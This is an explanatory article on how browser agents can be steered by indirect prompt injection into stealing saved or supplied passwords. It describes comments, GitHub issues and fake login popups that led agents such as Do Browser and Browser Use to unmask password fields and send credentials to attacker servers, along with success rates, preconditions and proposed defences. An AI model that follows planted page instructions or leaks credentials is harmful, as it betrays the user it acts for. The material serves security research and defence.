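# Password theft and account takeover through browser agents

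## How passwords reach a page and how a browser agent reads it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser on a user's behalf. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and moves between pages until the task is finished. Some agents come as part of a browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Gemini in Google Chrome. Others are extensions or run in a browser of their own. Many work in the browser where the user has saved passwords and is already logged in to accounts. An agent with that access can answer an email or change a booking without asking for a login, and anyone who steers the agent may get the same access. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers documented several ways to steer agents, some of which lead to a stolen password and others to account takeover.

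Suppose a user has a long product discussion open and asks the agent to summarise it. The agent collects the text of the page, including the comments, and sends it to a language model with the request. One comment, posted by a stranger, is unrelated to the product. It is disguised as a note on how to complete the summary, with instructions to visit another site and enter some information there. The user never sees this comment, but the model receives it along with the rest of the page, and nothing in the text reliably separates material to summarise from instructions to follow.

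The harm the comment can cause the user depends on how passwords get into pages and on what the agent can read and do once they are there.

### From the vault to the form

A password manager, which may be built into the browser or added to it, stores passwords in an encrypted store called a vault and fills them in. When the user first logs in to a site by hand, the manager offers to save the username and password, and it records where the login form was. *Automated Password Extraction Attack on Modern Password Managers* (Gonzalez, Chen and Jackson, 2013) compared how five browsers used that record. All five required the page's origin to match. The origin is the combination of scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host name and port that browsers use to tell sites apart. Internet Explorer also required the same path within the site.

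On the next visit, the manager finds a login form, compares the page with its records, and fills in the password only if they match. This protects well against phishing because even a perfect-looking copy of a bank's login page has a different host name, so the manager doesn't fill in the password. 1Password's support page *Princeton’s CITP Research* gives the example of a PayPal password, which its manager will not enter on an unrelated domain with "paypal" in front. Some managers also check where the form will send its data. Oesch and Ruoti (2019), in *That Was Then, This Is Now*, tested 13 password managers with forms whose destination had changed since the user saved the password. Three (KeePassXC, LastPass and Firefox) showed a warning, and only Firefox also refused to fill in the password.

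Filling, or autofill, writes the password as plain text into the DOM, the browser's live model of the page. The dots in a password field only hide the password on screen. A script running in the page's origin can read the password or change the field's type so that the browser shows it, and the vault's encryption prevents neither. When the user submits the form, the browser sends the password to the site's server, which usually returns a cookie. The cookie maintains a logged-in session, in which the site accepts further requests from this browser as the user's without asking for the password again.

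Anything that can read the page can read the password from the time the browser fills it in until the form is submitted. The origin check doesn't protect the password during that time, because the page has already passed it. The earlier the browser fills in the password, the longer it is exposed.

### When Chrome, Firefox and Safari fill

Firefox fills in passwords the earliest. With default settings and one saved login for a site, it enters the username and password as the page loads. The entry *need better wording for the "Autofill logins and passwords" preference checkbox*, in the public bug tracker of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, explains the setting. When the box is ticked, Firefox fills in the login without interaction, but the user has to act first if the box is unticked or there are several saved logins. The code suggests that Firefox still behaves this way. In a copy of Mozilla's source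 code from January 2026, a test checks that the form contains the saved login and that the user has not yet interacted with the document.

By default, Firefox fills in saved passwords automatically except on unencrypted HTTP pages. Mozilla's *make signon.autofillForms = false the default*, a request to turn automatic filling off by default on all pages, has gathered duplicates for years. One participant in the discussion suggested hiding filled values from third-party scripts, and another replied that the work would take "numerous quarters". Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox, has automatic filling off in the default profile that Wilkes (2026) edited in January.

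Chrome also fills in passwords on page load, but it withholds them from page scripts until the user first interacts with the page. *Fix check for user gesture on password autofill*, a February 2014 code review from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the mechanism. An earlier version had failed because it relied on a browser-wide signal of user activity, which did not distinguish between tabs. The new version checks input events as the browser receives them, records for each tab whether one has occurred, and resets that record when the tab moves to a new page. When a reviewer asked whether a script could fake the click, the engineer checked and found that script-generated clicks did not count. Doroshenko (2018), in *Do not reveal username value till user gesture*, extended the same delay to usernames.

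This protection does little on a page where people click anyway. varun.ch's *Browsers need to change how autofill works*, an undated blog post, reports from brief tests that a click anywhere could release the value in Chrome and that Firefox required no click. Chromium's engineers knew about this weakness. Chromium's *Fill on account select in the password manager behind a flag* describes an optional mode that leaves the fields empty until the user picks an account, so a stray click reveals nothing to an attacker. Google's current help page, *Manage passwords in Chrome*, describes a further optional check, off by default, that requires Windows Hello or the screen lock before filling.

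Chrome's barrier opens when an event comes through the browser's own input channel, whether or not a person caused it. An agent that sends its clicks through that channel would probably release the password, just as a human click does. This is an inference from the 2014 design, which was made with only page scripts in mind. An agent that creates events from within the page might not open the barrier at all.

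In varun.ch's test, Safari required a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, which an agent cannot supply, before it filled in the form. In 2013 Safari filled in passwords without any user action, but by version 12, which Oesch and Ruoti tested, it always required one. A participant in Mozilla's discussion noted that Safari then submits the form automatically, so the user doesn't have to click more often than before.

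| Browser | Default with one saved login | When a page script can first read the password | Stricter option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox | Fills on page load (HTTPS pages) | On page load | Turn automatic filling off; the user then has to act |
| Chrome | Fills on page load but holds the value back | After the first click or key press on the page | Windows Hello or screen lock before filling |
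| Safari | Fills after an explicit prompt | After the user approves | The prompt is already the default |

The evidence is strongest for Firefox. For Chrome, it consists of the older design records and varun.ch's test. For Safari's current behaviour, it comes mostly from that test.

### Password theft through autofill before agents

Most of these delays exist because researchers repeatedly showed how passwords could be stolen without them. In 2013 Gonzalez and colleagues built Lupin, a tool for an attacker on the same wireless network as the victim. When the victim opened any unencrypted page, Lupin added invisible iframes (embedded pages), each pointing to a site whose password the attacker wanted. When the browser requested those pages, Lupin answered in the sites' place with fake login forms. The origins matched because a browser can't verify who is answering over an unencrypted connection.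 The password manager filled in the forms, and a script sent the contents to the attacker.

The attack worked in Chrome and Firefox. Internet Explorer and Opera waited for a user action before filling in passwords, and Safari did not fill forms inside iframes. On one author's computer, Lupin tried 1,000 sites in under 35 seconds. The attack depended on login forms in unencrypted pages, which Gonzalez and colleagues found on at least 28% of the 45,000 most popular sites, including Facebook and Twitter. The true share was probably higher, because their crawler had trouble parsing 11,584 sites, which they counted as safe.

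Browsers have since closed much of this route. By 2019, Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera would not enter a password saved on an HTTPS page into a form on an HTTP page. Mozilla also separately stopped Firefox from filling forms on HTTP pages before the user had typed or selected a username.

Scripts on the genuine, encrypted page were harder to defend against. Researchers at Princeton found that tracking companies' scripts created fake login forms on ordinary websites and collected what the password manager filled in, to recognise visitors across sites. Oesch and Ruoti later found that only two of the 13 managers they studied, 1Password X and Safari, always required a user action before filling. Firefox, which did worst, also filled forms in iframes from other origins without any user action, so one malicious page could harvest passwords for many vulnerable sites. Oesch and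 Ruoti advised people not to use its password manager. They listed Chrome among the managers that always fill automatically, which is compatible with Chromium's barrier because the form fills at once but scripts get the value only later.

Gonzalez and colleagues thought that requiring a click before autofill would not solve the problem, since a script can wait until the user has filled the form and read it then. *Fill in the Blanks* (Lin, Ilia and Polakis, 2020) gives another reason for doubt. It studied addresses and payment cards, which browsers fill only after the user clicks and chooses. Among popular sites with forms that the browser filled, 24.5% in Firefox and 5.8% in Chrome also contained hidden fields. A user who agreed to fill in a country could hand over a home address without seeing it. Hidden fields can have innocent purposes, such as catching bots, so these figures are not counts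 of attacks, but they show that a page can hold much that the user doesn't see.

Stock and Johns proposed the most thorough remedy that Oesch and Ruoti examined. The password manager would put a random placeholder into the form and swap it for the real password only as the request left the browser. No script could read the password, because the DOM would never contain it. None of the 13 managers worked this way. Oesch and Ruoti tried to build it but found that browsers did not let extensions change the body of a request.

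Users got a more modest change in Firefox 67, where Mozilla's *Add an Allow/Disallow autofill password option* let them turn autofill off. In April 2026, whether Firefox should fill invisible fields at all was still an open question in Mozilla's tracker. One objection to leaving them empty is that an attacker could make the fields visible too briefly for the user to notice.

All the password attacks in this history needed a script on the page or control of the network, and the defences deal with scripts. A browser agent reads the page at the user's request, and an attacker only needs to plant text to reach it.

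### What an agent perceives and what it can do

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that browser agents share. The agent gathers the content of the current page and sends it to a language model with the task. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking a button. The agent carries it out and repeats the process with the changed page.

A browser agent can read a page in several ways. It can read the DOM, which gives the page's exact structure and may include things the user cannot see. It can read the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that the browser derives for screen readers, with the role and label of each control. Or it can take a screenshot and recognise text and buttons in the image. Some agents combine these methods. The choice matters for passwords because a screenshot of a filled password field shows dots, while the DOM holds the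 characters.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They tested one of these, ChatGPT Atlas, both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. Two configurations, Atlas in Agent Mode and Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome, revealed the password characters that the page displayed as dots, so both must have had more than a picture of the page. Claude for Chrome attributed its answer to a tool that reads the DOM, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that an agent's account of its own workings is not reliable evidence.

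| Agent | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads a masked password field | Types when the user asks | Runs scripts in the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | After permission to switch mode | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
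| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "no" in the table means that the agent did not perform the action, either because the product lacked the means or because the model refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner usually could not tell which. This matters because a cleverer injection may overcome a refusal but cannot supply a missing tool. Firefox was one of the clear cases of missing means, since its AI Mode received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button. The entries can also go out of date. Gemini, for example, gained the ability to type during the weeks of the study.

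An agent that can click, type and navigate can use most accounts. One that can also run scripts can execute any code inside a page, and Claude for Chrome did so at the researchers' request, even inside iframes from other origins. All seven products also saw the same personalised pages as the user, so they could reach any page behind a login if the user was logged in.

### Where the agent runs

How much there is to steal depends on the browser the agent works in. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three placements.

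An agent that runs as an extension works inside the user's own browser, with access to the user's tabs and logged-in sessions, and can exploit stored credentials. A local "clean browser" agent starts a fresh browser on the user's computer, without cookies or saved passwords. It has no account to misuse until the user logs in during the task or gives it a password, although it can still reach local files. A remote agent works in an isolated browser on another machine and has no access to the user's local files or browser state. Some remote agents, however, let the user log in and save that state for later sessions, as OpenAI's Operator did, so their browsers accumulate logins over time.

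Agents built into a browser do not fit neatly into this scheme, but their access is closest to that of the extension. In Atlas, the user had to switch Agent Mode to a logged-in state before it received personalised pages, and that setting then persisted.

### How text on a page becomes an instruction

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Shapira and colleagues divide it into four stages, and the comment in the product discussion goes through all of them. The attacker posts the comment, the agent collects it with the rest of the page, the model interprets it as part of the task and changes the plan, and the agent carries out the new plan with all the access it has. The attacker needs only permission to post a comment, money for an advertisement, or the user's email address, and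 doesn't need a flaw in the browser or control over the website. If the agent works from screenshots, the instructions can also be text inside an image.

Shapira and colleagues wrote injections that presented their instructions as help with the model's task, rather than telling it to abandon the task. This approach suits open-ended requests, such as a summary, because the model plans its own steps and an extra one does not look out of place. In tests on four agents (Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator), the injections caused nine kinds of harm, including password leakage, with success rates of 80% to 100%.

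Those numbers come from 2025 models and from attackers who had refined their wording, and they assume that the user doesn't intervene. About half a year later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried a much cruder test in which the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused, in some cases citing a rule against following instructions in web content. The two results are compatible, because an agent that refuses a crude injection may still follow a careful one. Neither study gives a success rate for careful injections against the models of late 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an arms race in which training alone cannot give guarantees, and they cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that prompt injection will remain a problem. They also expect little from warnings, because users learn to click them away.

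### Why the same-origin policy does not hold an agent

The same-origin policy, an old browser rule, should limit the damage because it stops content from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An attacker's page cannot read the balance on a bank's page that is open next to it, even if it embeds the bank's page in an iframe.

The same-origin policy restricts pages and their scripts, but a user can still read a number in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent acts in the user's place, so it can do the same. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes that earlier studies saw agents carry data and actions across origins that the browser keeps apart, and that one taxonomy of such attacks borrows an older security term, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority manages to use.

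Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how this could happen in a browser. The user opens a page that contains an iframe from another origin and asks the agent for a summary. An injection on the page gets the agent to include the iframe's content in the summary and enter it into a form, which submits itself to the attacker. The data crosses between origins even though the browser enforces its same-origin policy throughout. An attack in the opposite direction, where a malicious advertisement in an iframe takes content from the page around it, is more worrying. Sites with sensitive content often forbid other pages to embed them, but nearly any site may carry advertisements.

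Both directions worked in Atlas in Agent Mode. Gemini's Auto Browse, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions because they read across origins and could type, but the researchers had no working injection for them and did not try hard to find one. OpenAI declined the report on Atlas because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. That gap does limit the evidence, but the same-origin policy in these products is still only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

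An agent can act across origins as well as read across them. An injection on one site can make the agent fill in and submit a form on another site where the user is logged in. Account recovery, which restores access for someone who has lost a password, consists largely of reading a message in one place and acting on it in another. An agent's memory can also carry information between origins, without any injection. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals their invented user Alice liked, and it listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages on different sites.

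*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to the agents. Two vendors have taken steps in that direction. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google's design for Gemini in Chrome limits the agent to origins "related to the task at hand", but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not establish how Chrome decides which origins are related, or whether a malicious page can influence the decision.

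## Do Browser and the saved Facebook password

In one demonstration in *Mind the Web*, a comment on a travel website led an agent to give away a Facebook password. Shapira and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used Do Browser, a Chrome extension that runs in the user's own browser. The agent read the comment on one site, opened the login form of another and sent the password to a third. No page broke the same-origin policy, because the agent carried the data between sites.

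### The demonstration

The researchers' own travel site, City-Explorer, described European cities and let visitors log in and leave comments with text or images. The researchers posted comments containing instructions, as an attacker would, and then gave an agent an ordinary user task, such as summarising the page. They planted instructions only on City-Explorer, not on Facebook, and used test accounts on Facebook and other outside sites.

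In the Facebook demonstration, the planted instructions directed Do Browser to a Facebook login form, where the browser had filled in the saved username and password. The agent made the masked password visible and sent the login details to a server the researchers controlled.

Shapira and colleagues assume that the user leaves the agent to work alone. This assumption matters here because Do Browser works in the user's own browser, where someone watching the screen might have noticed a Facebook login form, with the password in plain text, during a task about European cities.

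Many websites strip script code from comments, and a site can use a content security policy to restrict where its scripts may come from. Neither protection could stop this comment, because it was ordinary prose and the only code that acted on it was the agent's own. The agent also didn't need to break into the browser's password database. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent cannot read the database directly, but it can use what autofill puts into a form.

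### What the dots hide

MDN's developer reference page *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value* explains that the dots in a password field hide the password from people nearby. Gustafson, in *Spellcheckers exfiltrating PII… not so fast*, found that Chrome and Edge also left password fields out of the text they sent to online spell-checkers. Neither measure affects code that can read the page.

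Suppose the browser has filled in the saved password, "teal-Otter-58", and, if the browser is Chrome, has already let scripts read it. What an agent sees then depends on how it reads the page.

| What the agent reads | While the field's type is "password" | After the type changes to "text" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A screenshot | ••••••••••••• | teal-Otter-58 |
| The field's current value in the DOM | teal-Otter-58 | teal-Otter-58 |
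| The page's HTML source | On most sites, a password field with no value | On most sites, a text field with no value |

The last row shows that "reading the DOM" can mean two things. An agent may receive the page's HTML as text, or it may have a tool that gets a field's current value from the browser. *Exposing and Addressing Security Vulnerabilities in Browser Text Input Fields* (Nayak, Khandelwal and Fawaz, 2023) examined 7,140 websites with password fields. On 1,100 of them (about 15%), including Gmail, the password also appeared in the HTML source, because the site copied each keystroke into it. On Facebook, the source did not contain the password, but a script could still read it as the field's value.

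An agent that received only Facebook's HTML source would therefore have seen an empty field, both before and after the field's type changed. But Shapira and colleagues list Do Browser as an agent that reads the DOM and can also use screenshots, so it could read a password that appeared on the screen.

### Reading the value, changing the type, pressing the button

An agent can get from the dots to the characters in three ways, and each needs a different tool.

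To read the password directly, an agent needs a tool that queries the field or runs a script in the page. A user who is watching still sees the same row of dots, and the password appears only in the data that the agent collects or sends.

Changing the field's type requires a tool that can alter the DOM. The browser then displays the password on the screen, at least for a moment, and the agent can read it from a screenshot. Shapira and colleagues list this method and querying stored values as examples of credential theft. They write that the agent in the Facebook case unmasked the password, which suggests that it changed the type, but they don't give the exact step.

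If the browser has filled in a password and the site has a "show password" button, an agent could reveal the password just by clicking the button. The site's script unmasks the field, often by changing its type, and the agent reads the password from the screen. The agent would not need access to the DOM. *Mind the Web* does not demonstrate this method.

Web developers discussed the problem long before browser agents existed. In 2015, a participant in the forum of the WICG, a community group that discusses proposed web features, asked whether browsers should refuse to reveal an autofilled password when a script changes the password field to a text field. The participant also wanted sites to be able to detect autofill so they could offer the "show password" option only when it was safe. Another participant replied that an attacker with access to the browser could get the password anyway. That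 is correct for an attacker who can run scripts, but it is less convincing for an agent that can only click and take screenshots, because the agent would see only dots if the browser refused to unmask autofilled passwords.

### What has to be in place

The theft depends on several conditions, and it fails if any one of them is missing:

- **A saved login.** The browser or password manager must hold a password for the site. The login form must also appear, which usually means that the user is logged out there.
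- **A completed fill.** The password must be in the field before the agent looks for it. The order matters if the agent changes the field's type. When Oesch and Ruoti tested 13 password managers in 2019, only Dashlane would fill a password into a field whose type was already "text".
- **A way to see the characters.** The agent needs a tool that reads or alters the DOM. Where the site has a "show password" button, a click and a screenshot may be enough.
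- **A way to send the password out.** The agent must be able to open an address, submit a form or post a message that reaches the attacker.

The attack also requires the model to follow the planted instructions. The other conditions were ordinary features of Do Browser and its browser. An agent needs to fill in forms and move between sites to be useful, and people save passwords so that forms fill in automatically. Websites cannot easily opt out of autofill. HTML has an attribute for marking fields that should be left empty, but none of the password managers that Oesch and Ruoti tested obeyed it on password fields.

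Shapira and colleagues propose defences that would remove some of these conditions, such as limiting the agent to the sites and tools its task requires. An agent summarising a page about cities has no reason to open Facebook, so a list of permitted sites would have stopped this attack. However, an agent with a broader task may need sites that nobody thought to list.

Another proposal is to have a second language model check each action before the agent takes it. This model would receive the user's request and the proposed action but not the web page, so the comment could not influence it directly. A visit to a Facebook login form would look odd when the user had asked for a summary. But if the checking model also received the agent's reasoning, it might be exposed to the attacker's explanation of why the visit was helpful. The researchers also suggest asking the user to confirm sensitive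 actions, though this would interrupt the work the user wanted to delegate. They did not test any of these defences against the Facebook attack.

### Does an agent's click count as the user's?

Do Browser works in Chrome, which withholds an autofilled password from page scripts until the user interacts with the page. The agent's own clicks may count as that interaction, probably depending on how it makes them.

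An extension can create a click event by running a script in the page. Buttons on the page may respond to the event, but Chrome's 2014 barrier ignored such clicks.

An extension can also use Chrome's debugging interface to send a click through the browser's own input system, which looks like a mouse click to the page. Such a click would probably open the barrier, although no published test confirms this for current versions of Chrome. The test by varun.ch did not involve an agent or compare kinds of click.

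The Facebook demonstration doesn't settle the question. Under the 2014 design, Chrome cleared its record of earlier input whenever a tab moved to a new page, so a click on City-Explorer could not have released a password on Facebook. If Chrome still worked this way in 2025, Do Browser may have sent a browser-level click or key press on the Facebook page, or one of the researchers may have clicked there while preparing the demonstration. The agent may instead have taken the password from the screen without a script reading the value. Shapira and colleagues do not report how Do Browser clicked or whether anyone else touched the page.

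To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could save an invented login for a test page and have an agent open the page without interacting with it at first. The page would record whether its scripts could read the password before any click, after a script-generated click, and after a browser-level click. The results would matter for every agent that works in Chrome because they would show whether the barrier still protects saved passwords once an agent is in control.

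### What the success rates cover

The abstract of *Mind the Web* mentions password theft alongside success rates of 80% to 100%, but those rates do not cover it, and the researchers report none for it.

The rates come from experiments with a different agent, Browser Use, running on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shapira and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that disabled the agent or redirected it to another site succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials. Stealing a local file and posting on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%. Some of the more complex attacks needed slight rewording for particular models.

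Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a rate for credential theft. The appendix adds only a screenshot of the Facebook result and a summary of the preconditions. The Browser Use figures are a poor substitute because that agent starts in a clean browser with no saved passwords.

The evidence on the saved Facebook password is a single documented success. It proves that the whole sequence was possible with Do Browser in 2025, but doesn't show how often the attack worked or how many attempts came before it. The researchers ran Do Browser and Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4.1, and do not name the one behind the Facebook result.

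The paper's category for this attack, "credentials hijack", is also much broader than the demonstration. It includes password resets, in which an agent with access to a logged-in session starts a reset or sends recovery information to the attacker. Shapira and colleagues describe this but document no case of it. They also list clean-browser agents and remote agents that keep logins as vulnerable to credential theft, but demonstrated the theft only with an extension.

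*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports how often an agent leaked login details under a different attack, in which a malicious browser extension adds text to every login page the agent visits. The researchers used an automated search to find text that worked on copies of eight login pages, then tried it on eleven others. The agent leaked the username, the password or both on six of the eleven (55%).

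This figure cannot fill the gap in *Mind the Web* because it comes from only eleven pages and counts a leaked username as a success even if the password stays secret. The attacker also needs much more access than someone who posts a comment. An extension that can add text to a login page can usually read the password field itself, as earlier research on ordinary extensions showed.

### Ordinary extensions in 2023

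Nayak and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison began their study after noticing a password in the source code of a Google login page. The university's *Your browser extension could grab your password and sensitive info* quotes Nayak as saying they were "just messing around with login pages" at the time.

Researchers built an extension that could read password fields and ran it on the 10,000 most popular web domains. A crawler found login pages on 8,410 of them and password fields on 7,140. The crawler typed an invented password into each field, and the extension recovered it every time. The test didn't use autofilled passwords, but scripts can read those the same way once the browser has released them.

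Nayak and colleagues found that about 17,300 extensions in the Chrome Web Store, or 12.5%, had the permissions needed to read sensitive fields on every website. These extensions included Adblock Plus and Honey, each with more than 10 million users. The percentage is best treated as approximate because it implies a total of about 138,000 extensions, while the paper gives 160,000 elsewhere.

To find extensions that used their permission to read passwords, the researchers selected 28,000 whose code appeared to look for input fields. They ran these on the login pages of Facebook and Citibank and checked whether each one stored an invented password in a variable. In 190 cases, the extension did. Some of these were password managers, which need the password to work, and storing a password does not prove that an extension sent it anywhere. But the test missed extensions that used a password without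 storing it, or that waited before acting.

The researchers also submitted their own extension to the Chrome Web Store, disguised as an assistant that offered ChatGPT-like functions on any website. They chose this disguise because such an assistant has a plausible reason to ask for access to every page. The extension passed review, and they removed it immediately without publishing it.

An honest agent extension asks for similar access, and reviewing its code cannot protect it from injection. Chrome's current rules require all of an extension's code to be in the package that Google reviews, so that an attacker cannot add harmful code later. But a browser agent takes new instructions from the user while it runs, and a planted comment can supply instructions in the same way, so reviewed code that is harmless in itself can still carry out a theft.

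Nayak and colleagues proposed two defences. One was a replacement password field that websites could install. It kept the real password in a private store and gave other scripts only a masked version, so changing the type to "text" would reveal only the mask. It would also warn the user if another script replaced the field. The field still worked with autofill, but it could not stop a script that recorded keystrokes or placed a fake box over it. The other defence was a browser that alerts the user whenever a script reads a password field. The researchers built only a prototype, which wrote a log entry when a script used one of the many ways to find a field. Neither defence helped on the sites that copied the password into their HTML source.

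This research was about code written to read passwords. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing attacks on agents, notes that such work did not model web agents, which also have to decide whether a login page belongs to their task. In the City-Explorer demonstration, Do Browser got that decision wrong before it did anything with the password.

### Do Browser since the demonstration

Shapira and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all four agents before submitting the paper. They record a reply only from Browser Use, whose developers agreed that defending against prompt injection requires several layers of protection, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges.

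In November 2025, Do Browser version 2.0.11 had 7,000 users in the Chrome Web Store. By May 2026, the extension had reached version 3.1.26. In the store description for that version, the developer advertises work across several tabs and says that Do Browser "writes and runs code behind the scenes". The developer mentions no special handling of password fields and no fix for the reported attack, but a store description is marketing and could easily omit a security change.

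The models have changed as well. AI Agent Store, a directory of agent products, lists a 23 September 2026 release that made GPT-6 Luna the default on Do Browser's hosted plans. Users can also connect their own accounts with other model providers, so agents running on the same version of the extension may differ in how well they resist injection. No published test has repeated the Facebook attack on these newer versions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner's experiments in early 2026 did not include Do Browser.

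## Passwords given to the agent: Browser Use and LoginTrap

In the Facebook demonstration, the browser's password manager had to recognise the login page before a password could be stolen. An agent can also get a password without a manager. A user may include one in a request to log in and download an invoice, or a developer may write one into the configuration of a program that automates a task. In both cases there is no record of which site the password belongs to, so no software can check whether the page belongs to that site. The agent has to decide whether to enter the password in a form.

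### How Browser Use supplied passwords in 2025

Browser Use is an open-source framework for building browser agents, so outsiders can read exactly how its code handles a password, which they can't do with Operator or Comet. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, analysed version 0.1.44. They chose it partly because it was popular, with more than 60,000 stars on its code repository, and partly because it scored highest (89.1%) among the agents they compared on WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday web tasks.

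The framework was meant to keep passwords away from the language model. A developer who wants an agent to log in to a shop gives the framework the real password and a label for it, such as "shop_password". Only the label goes into the prompt. To log in, the model returns an instruction to type "shop_password" into a particular field, and the framework substitutes the real password as it carries out the instruction.

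This keeps the password out of the prompts sent to the company running the model. It does little against a fake site, because the framework substitutes the real password wherever the model enters the placeholder. If the model enters "shop_password" into an attacker's form, the attacker receives the real password, even though the model never saw it.

A separate setting let the developer list the domains the agent could visit. Mudryi and colleagues think the designers meant this list to work with the labels, but found no code connecting the two. The agent could therefore enter a shop's password on any domain it could visit, which meant any domain on the web if the developer left the list empty.

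The list also had a bug. Before opening an address, the framework extracted the host name and accepted it if it matched a listed domain or one of its subdomains. But a web address can carry login details in front of the host name, and the check could match a permitted name in those details and approve the address, while the browser went to a different host. The bug is listed as CVE-2025-47241 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Mudryi and colleagues give its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

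### Page text in the same prompt as the secrets

The framework also had a more basic weakness in how it built prompts. Each prompt contained the framework's standing instructions, the user's task, the labels of the available secrets and the text of the current page. The standing instructions included no warning to distrust instructions found on a page, and the framework had no way to add an outside checker.

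Mudryi and colleagues also object that the page text came last in the prompt, citing research in which models attended more to the beginning and end of a prompt than to the middle. This objection is less certain, because the page comes last in the paper's sample prompt but before the user's task in a list elsewhere in the paper. The attack would probably not depend on the order anyway, because nothing in the prompt marked the page as untrusted.

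To demonstrate the attack, the researchers posted text in an issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. They gave an agent running on GPT-4o an invented username and password and asked it to read the issues. The planted text replaced that task with instructions to open a site the researchers controlled and submit the username and password there. The researchers rate this weakness at 8.8 out of 10, and it has no CVE number. They describe the exploit as working but don't report how many times they ran it or how often it succeeded.

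The agent in this demonstration had no list of permitted domains, so the attack did not need the registered bug, and updating to version 0.1.45 would not have stopped it. A working list that left out the attacker's site would have stopped it, but an agent could still leak a password on a permitted site, for example by posting it in a public GitHub comment. To prevent that, the framework would have to restrict each password to its own site, as a password manager does.

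The analysis describes Browser Use as it was in May 2025. It does not establish how current versions handle secrets, including whether they tie each one to a site.

Mudryi and colleagues also review general defences. In AgentDojo, a test suite for injection attacks on agents, a detector that scanned for injections reduced the attacks' success rate from about 25% to about 8%. One design splits the agent into a planner, which never sees raw untrusted text, and an executor, which does. It reduced the success rate to 0% in benchmarks, but is harder to apply to a browser agent, whose next step often depends on what the page contains. A layer of fixed rules between the model and its tools could also refuse to send a secret to an unapproved address, however persuasive the page was. The researchers did not build any of these defences into Browser Use.

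### LoginTrap: a login that looks like part of the task

The text on GitHub contained an explicit request for the secrets, which a well-trained model might detect. *LoginTrap*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Tongji University in China, describes a less direct attack. It misleads the agent into treating a login as necessary for the user's task, and the agent then hands over the data as part of logging in.

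The attacker copies a real web page and adds a popup with a message that login is required to continue. The popup has a login button and a close button. Suppose the user has asked the agent to compare prices on a travel site. The agent could close the popup and continue the task, but if it clicks the login button, it reaches a fake login page with a description that matches the copied site. The agent fills in the form, and the attacker gets what it entered.

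The data came from "background information," the researchers' term for invented personal details that they gave the agent along with the task. This is like a user telling an assistant at the start everything it may need. Each run began in a Chrome browser with no earlier state, so there was no password manager that could refuse to fill in a login on the false page.

The attacker doesn't know the user's task, the agent or the model. GPT-4o wrote the popup text from the content of each page. Two evaluating models then predicted what an agent would do, and the researchers accepted a text at once only if both predicted a click on the login button. One evaluator had an added reminder to avoid suspicious instructions on web pages, so the accepted popups had got past a mild version of a common defence before the main experiment.

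### How often the agents logged in

The researchers copied 80 pages from travel, service, information, shopping and entertainment sites. They paired these with 1,175 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, such as searching for information or comparing products. The agent could take at most five steps per run. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the fake login button and then entered invented sensitive data into the form.

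Four models ran in Browser Use: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of runs and entered the data in 86%. After clicking, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the user's task more often than Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did. *LoginTrap* suggests that a model that is better at completing tasks may also be better at completing the attacker's task. That is plausible, but four models are too few to test it.

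The researchers also tested each page nine times, running each of three tasks three times. All 80 pages produced at least one leak with every model. An attacker who can wait for repeated visits, from the same agent or different ones, therefore doesn't need a high success rate on any single visit.

To test whether the agent's design mattered, the researchers kept GPT-4o as the model and compared Browser Use with two other systems, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The attack succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs, depending on the system, averaging 79%. LiteWebAgent first describes an action and then looks for the matching element on the page. This extra stage may cause mistakes, such as choosing the wrong element or missing a field. If so, the attack's lower success rate against LiteWebAgent is due more to these mistakes than to any resistance to the attack. Skyvern has a planner, an actor and a validator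 that checks progress. Once the plan includes a login, the validator may only help the agent finish it rather than guard against the attack.

*LoginTrap* reports success rates for sensitive data in general and does not separate passwords from other personal details, so the 86% is not a rate of password theft alone.

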